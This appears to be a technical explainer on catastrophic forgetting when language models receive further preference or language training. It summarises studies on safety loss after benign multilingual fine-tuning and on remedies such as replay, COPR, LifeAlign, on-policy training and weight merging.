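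An average margin can rise even when the model gets worse on some pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by about 10 points, so large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others. The change also depended on how strongly the model had favoured the chosen response. The pairs on which it had been most confident lost the most when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, but gained the most on UltraFeedback.

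Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The cosine similarity was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, so the gradients were almost at right angles. They conclude that direct opposition between the objectives is probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggest indirect drift or an imbalance in the strength of the two signals instead.

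The curvature term in the formula above could produce such drift. Noise could also hide some opposition between gradients, because gradients from small batches are very noisy. If noise made up 90% of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.07 would appear as −0.007.

All these results come from one model and from the probabilities of fixed responses. They don't show whether users would notice a difference in the text the model writes.

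### Safety after harmless training in another language

Training a model on a new language can affect its safety even when the training data contains nothing about safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers with the help of a language model and translated them into eight languages. They then trained six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time, using supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs.

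They tested each model on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its training data. The next table shows what percentage of the English requests each of the three smallest models answered.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned in English | Tuned in Portuguese | Tuned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
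| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Training Gemma and Llama on Portuguese and Hindi data damaged their safety in English more than training on English data did. Hindi training made Llama answer more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi, where the rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. Qwen's apparent improvement in safety may reflect a loss of quality, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests.

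The larger models changed less on the whole, but after training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Testing only in English could have missed this increase, because the versions of this model tuned in other languages generally answered fewer harmful requests in English.

The training settings had a large effect on safety. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced the scaling of the LoRA update to a quarter, the share of English requests that Gemma 3 1B answered after Hindi training fell from 76.8% to 44.8%, and Llama's fell from 50.5% to 43.0%. Both models were still less safe than before tuning. Scores on a knowledge test were a poor guide to these changes, because they moved in the same direction as safety in some models and in the opposite direction in others.

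The size of the change in a model's internal representations also did not reliably predict how much its safety changed. In five of the six models, English training moved the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts furthest, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original level of safety. Methods such as MPO penalise changes in the model's representations of English prompts, but a small change in representation does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, so developers still need to test behaviour directly.

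The experiment doesn't show whether DPO would have the same effect. But preference data for a new language may also consist mostly of harmless requests, and the DPO loss on that data would then do nothing directly to preserve refusals.

### What the remedies have been tested on

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit forgetting, mostly for training on new tasks. Only one group of the experiments below added languages, and it used no preference pairs.

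| Remedy | Training in the experiments | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and COPR | Preference optimisation | Three tasks in sequence |
| LifeAlign | Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO | Six tasks in sequence |
| On-policy data | Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on checkable answers | One new task at a time |
| Merging and weight differences | Continued pre-training | One or two languages |

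### Replaying old pairs

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new training. The loss then includes a term for German again, although a small sample of pairs stands in for the full set. NS-DPO does the opposite, giving old judgements less weight. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for training models in stages, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that keeping the original examples raises storage costs and privacy concerns.

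Replay also takes more compute as languages accumulate. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs in each of 22 languages and adds 10,000 pairs in another. Replaying 5% of the old data means training on 11,000 old pairs, which is more than the number of new ones. Replaying 1% reduces this to 2,200, but leaves only 100 for each old language.

DPO may overfit such small samples because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *COPR* (2024) addresses this by giving each preference a finite target. For every prompt, it takes the ranked responses in the dataset and calculates how the best policy would divide probability among them:

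$$P^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model from the previous stage. The sum covers only the responses in the dataset, which avoids computing the intractable constant $Z(x)$. The reward $r$ depends only on rank. With two responses, the better one gets 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. If the old model finds them equally likely and $\beta=1$, the target is 73% for the better response and 27% for the worse one. Training moves the model towards this split, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap between the two probabilities.

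During later stages, COPR replays some old prompts and compares the model's current split with the stored target. The KL divergence between them should not exceed its value at the start of the stage. If it does, the algorithm increases the weight on the old task until the divergence falls back to that value.

The main experiment trained Llama 7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews. The table gives the average final score, rated from 0 to 1 by other models, and the average drop in scores on earlier tasks.

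| Method | Old data replayed | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPR without its constraint | none | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| COPR | 1% | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| COPR | 2% | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| COPR | 5% | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| COPR | 10% | 0.784 | 0.019 |
| DPO with replay | 5% | 0.758 | 0.024 |

Replaying 1% of the old data brought most of the improvement in the final score. Retraining with RLHF on all the data averaged 0.786, hardly more than COPR with 10% replay. When both methods replayed 5%, COPR forgot slightly more than DPO but had a higher final score because it had learned the tasks better in the first place.

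COPR also includes supervised training on the best response. Without this training, its final score was almost the same (0.773) and its forgetting fell to 0.022, slightly below DPO's. DPO with simple replay is therefore a reasonable alternative, at least on these three tasks.

### Protecting old preferences in the loss and the weights

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combine replay with two other measures. They first change the DPO loss so that training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet learned:

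$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\sigma(m))^2\log\sigma(m)$$

The extra factor shrinks as the reward margin $m$ grows. This effect is clearest in the gradient, which determines how much each pair contributes to the model's update.

| Reward margin | Pull under DPO | Pull under LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

A German pair with a margin of 2 would have almost no influence, while one whose margin had fallen to −2 would have more influence than under DPO. Li and colleagues describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's for pairs with a margin of zero or less, but the extra factor is only 0.25 at zero.

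LifeAlign measures margins from the unadapted model. If each stage instead used the previous stage's model as its reference, as in Bhandari and colleagues' training, every old pair would start again at a margin of zero and have the same loss as a pair the model had not yet learned.

LifeAlign's second measure edits the weight change from each stage before adding it to the model. It breaks the change into components and keeps enough of the largest ones to account for 90% of its squared size. It then splits the result into a part that overlaps with changes from earlier stages and a part at right angles to them, and halves only the overlapping part.

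The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on six tasks, one after another, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. In the table, the change on earlier tasks is measured from the end of training on each task to the end of the whole sequence. A language model judged the answers.

| Training | Change on earlier tasks | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
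| New loss, unedited weights | −4.5 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary loss, edited weights | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All tasks together | – | 57.0 |

Editing the weights prevented more forgetting than changing the loss. On earlier tasks, the average of the judge's score and two measures of word overlap rose 0.9 points with LifeAlign, fell 4.5 with replay and fell 13.4 with neither.

The reason the editing works is less clear. If changes from different stages are as close to right angles as those Bhandari and colleagues measured, they barely overlap, and halving the overlap would make little difference. Dropping the small components might then matter more. But Li and colleagues got the best performance by halving the overlap rather than removing it or keeping all of it, so the changes in their experiment may have overlapped more.

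Each stage began with three epochs of supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate 20 times that of DPO. This fine-tuning may have caused much of the forgetting that LifeAlign prevented, so adding a language with DPO alone might cause less forgetting.

### Training on the model's own responses

Old data may be unnecessary if the new training changes the model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same level of success on a new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty.

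The researchers attribute this to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would almost never write. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

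The small experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary to limit forgetting. A network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The researchers calculated which correct labels would change the original network least and used them for supervised training. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the choice of training data mattered more than the algorithm.

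If this relationship also holds across languages, developers could measure how far Turkish training has moved the model on Turkish prompts and expect larger losses in other languages when the distance is greater. DPO's reference model would also protect German indirectly if it keeps the Turkish answers close to the original ones. None of these experiments varied the language, so the relationship may not hold across languages.

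In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually had little effect on forgetting, and the source of the responses mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it.

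A simulation illustrates why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. One peak of a probability distribution stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised training stretches the new peak to cover the target, then takes probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning shifts the new peak and leaves the old one mostly intact. When the starting distribution has only one peak, however, supervised training causes slightly less forgetting. The advantage of on-policy data therefore depends on what the model can already do, and may be smaller for a language it can barely write.

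Evidence from multilingual training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw little damage from DPO on a model's own responses and much larger losses from supervised fine-tuning on translations. But Dobler and colleagues found that group relative policy optimisation, which also used the model's own responses, sometimes destroyed much of its ability in hard mathematics.

These two forgetting studies also used answers that a program could check. Preference training needs a reward model to score fresh responses, and in a language such as Bodo those scores may be little better than chance. On-policy training might then preserve the model's performance in German while teaching it very little about good answers in Bodo.

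### Merging models and adding weight differences

Another way to avoid forgetting is to train for each language separately and combine the weights afterwards. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with continued pre-training, which trains a model on ordinary text in the new language. They added Galician, Swahili and Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1.2 billion tokens for each.

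Updating all the weights caused severe forgetting. On XCOPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, guessing would give 50%. Training on Swahili raised the Swahili score from 55.0% to 66.8% but lowered the Spanish score from 81.4% to 57.4%.

Owodunni and Kumar's method, LayRA, trains LoRA matrices in the first ten and last two layers, along with the layers that convert text to vectors and back. It leaves the middle layers unchanged to preserve the model's core abilities. This design draws on earlier findings that multilingual models handle the language of the text in their first and last layers and reason in English in between. With LayRA, Swahili reached 64.6% and Spanish fell to 69.6%. Ordinary LoRA in every layer did about as well on this test, with 66.2% and 70.6%.

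Owodunni and Kumar added two languages either by training on one after the other or by training two copies of the model and averaging their weights. The next table compares these approaches on XCOPA, using LayRA in every case.

| Training | English | Spanish | Galician | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.0 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 55.0 |
| Both languages together | 86.0 | 76.8 | 60.8 | 63.4 |
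| Galician, then Swahili | 81.0 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| Swahili, then Galician | 83.0 | 76.4 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Average of two models | 87.0 | 78.8 | 60.2 | 58.2 |

Averaging preserved English and Spanish best but taught the model less Swahili than joint training did. The arithmetic suggests one reason. If $\Delta_{\text{gl}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{sw}}$ are the changes that Galician and Swahili training make to the original weights $\theta_0$, then

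$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\Delta_{\text{gl}})+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\Delta_{\text{sw}})=\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{\text{gl}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{\text{sw}}.$$

The merged model keeps only half of each change, so some of its better retention may come from smaller changes to its weights. With ten languages, a plain average would keep a tenth of each change.

The same arithmetic can add a language to a model that already follows instructions. Owodunni and Kumar subtracted the original pre-trained weights from those of the model trained on the new language, multiplied the difference by 0.7 and added the result to the weights of the instruction-tuned version of Llama. This required no instruction data in the new language. Scores on a test of logical inference improved in all three languages, Swahili, Urdu and Galician. Mathematics scores improved in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician, and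 general knowledge scores fell in Urdu and Galician.

The adapted models still scored well in English on the same three tests, sometimes better than the instruction-tuned models they came from. But the tests covered only inference, mathematics and knowledge. They included no harmful requests and did not compare open-ended answers. Given the findings of Hawkins and colleagues, a developer using this method would need to check refusals separately, in both English and the new language.
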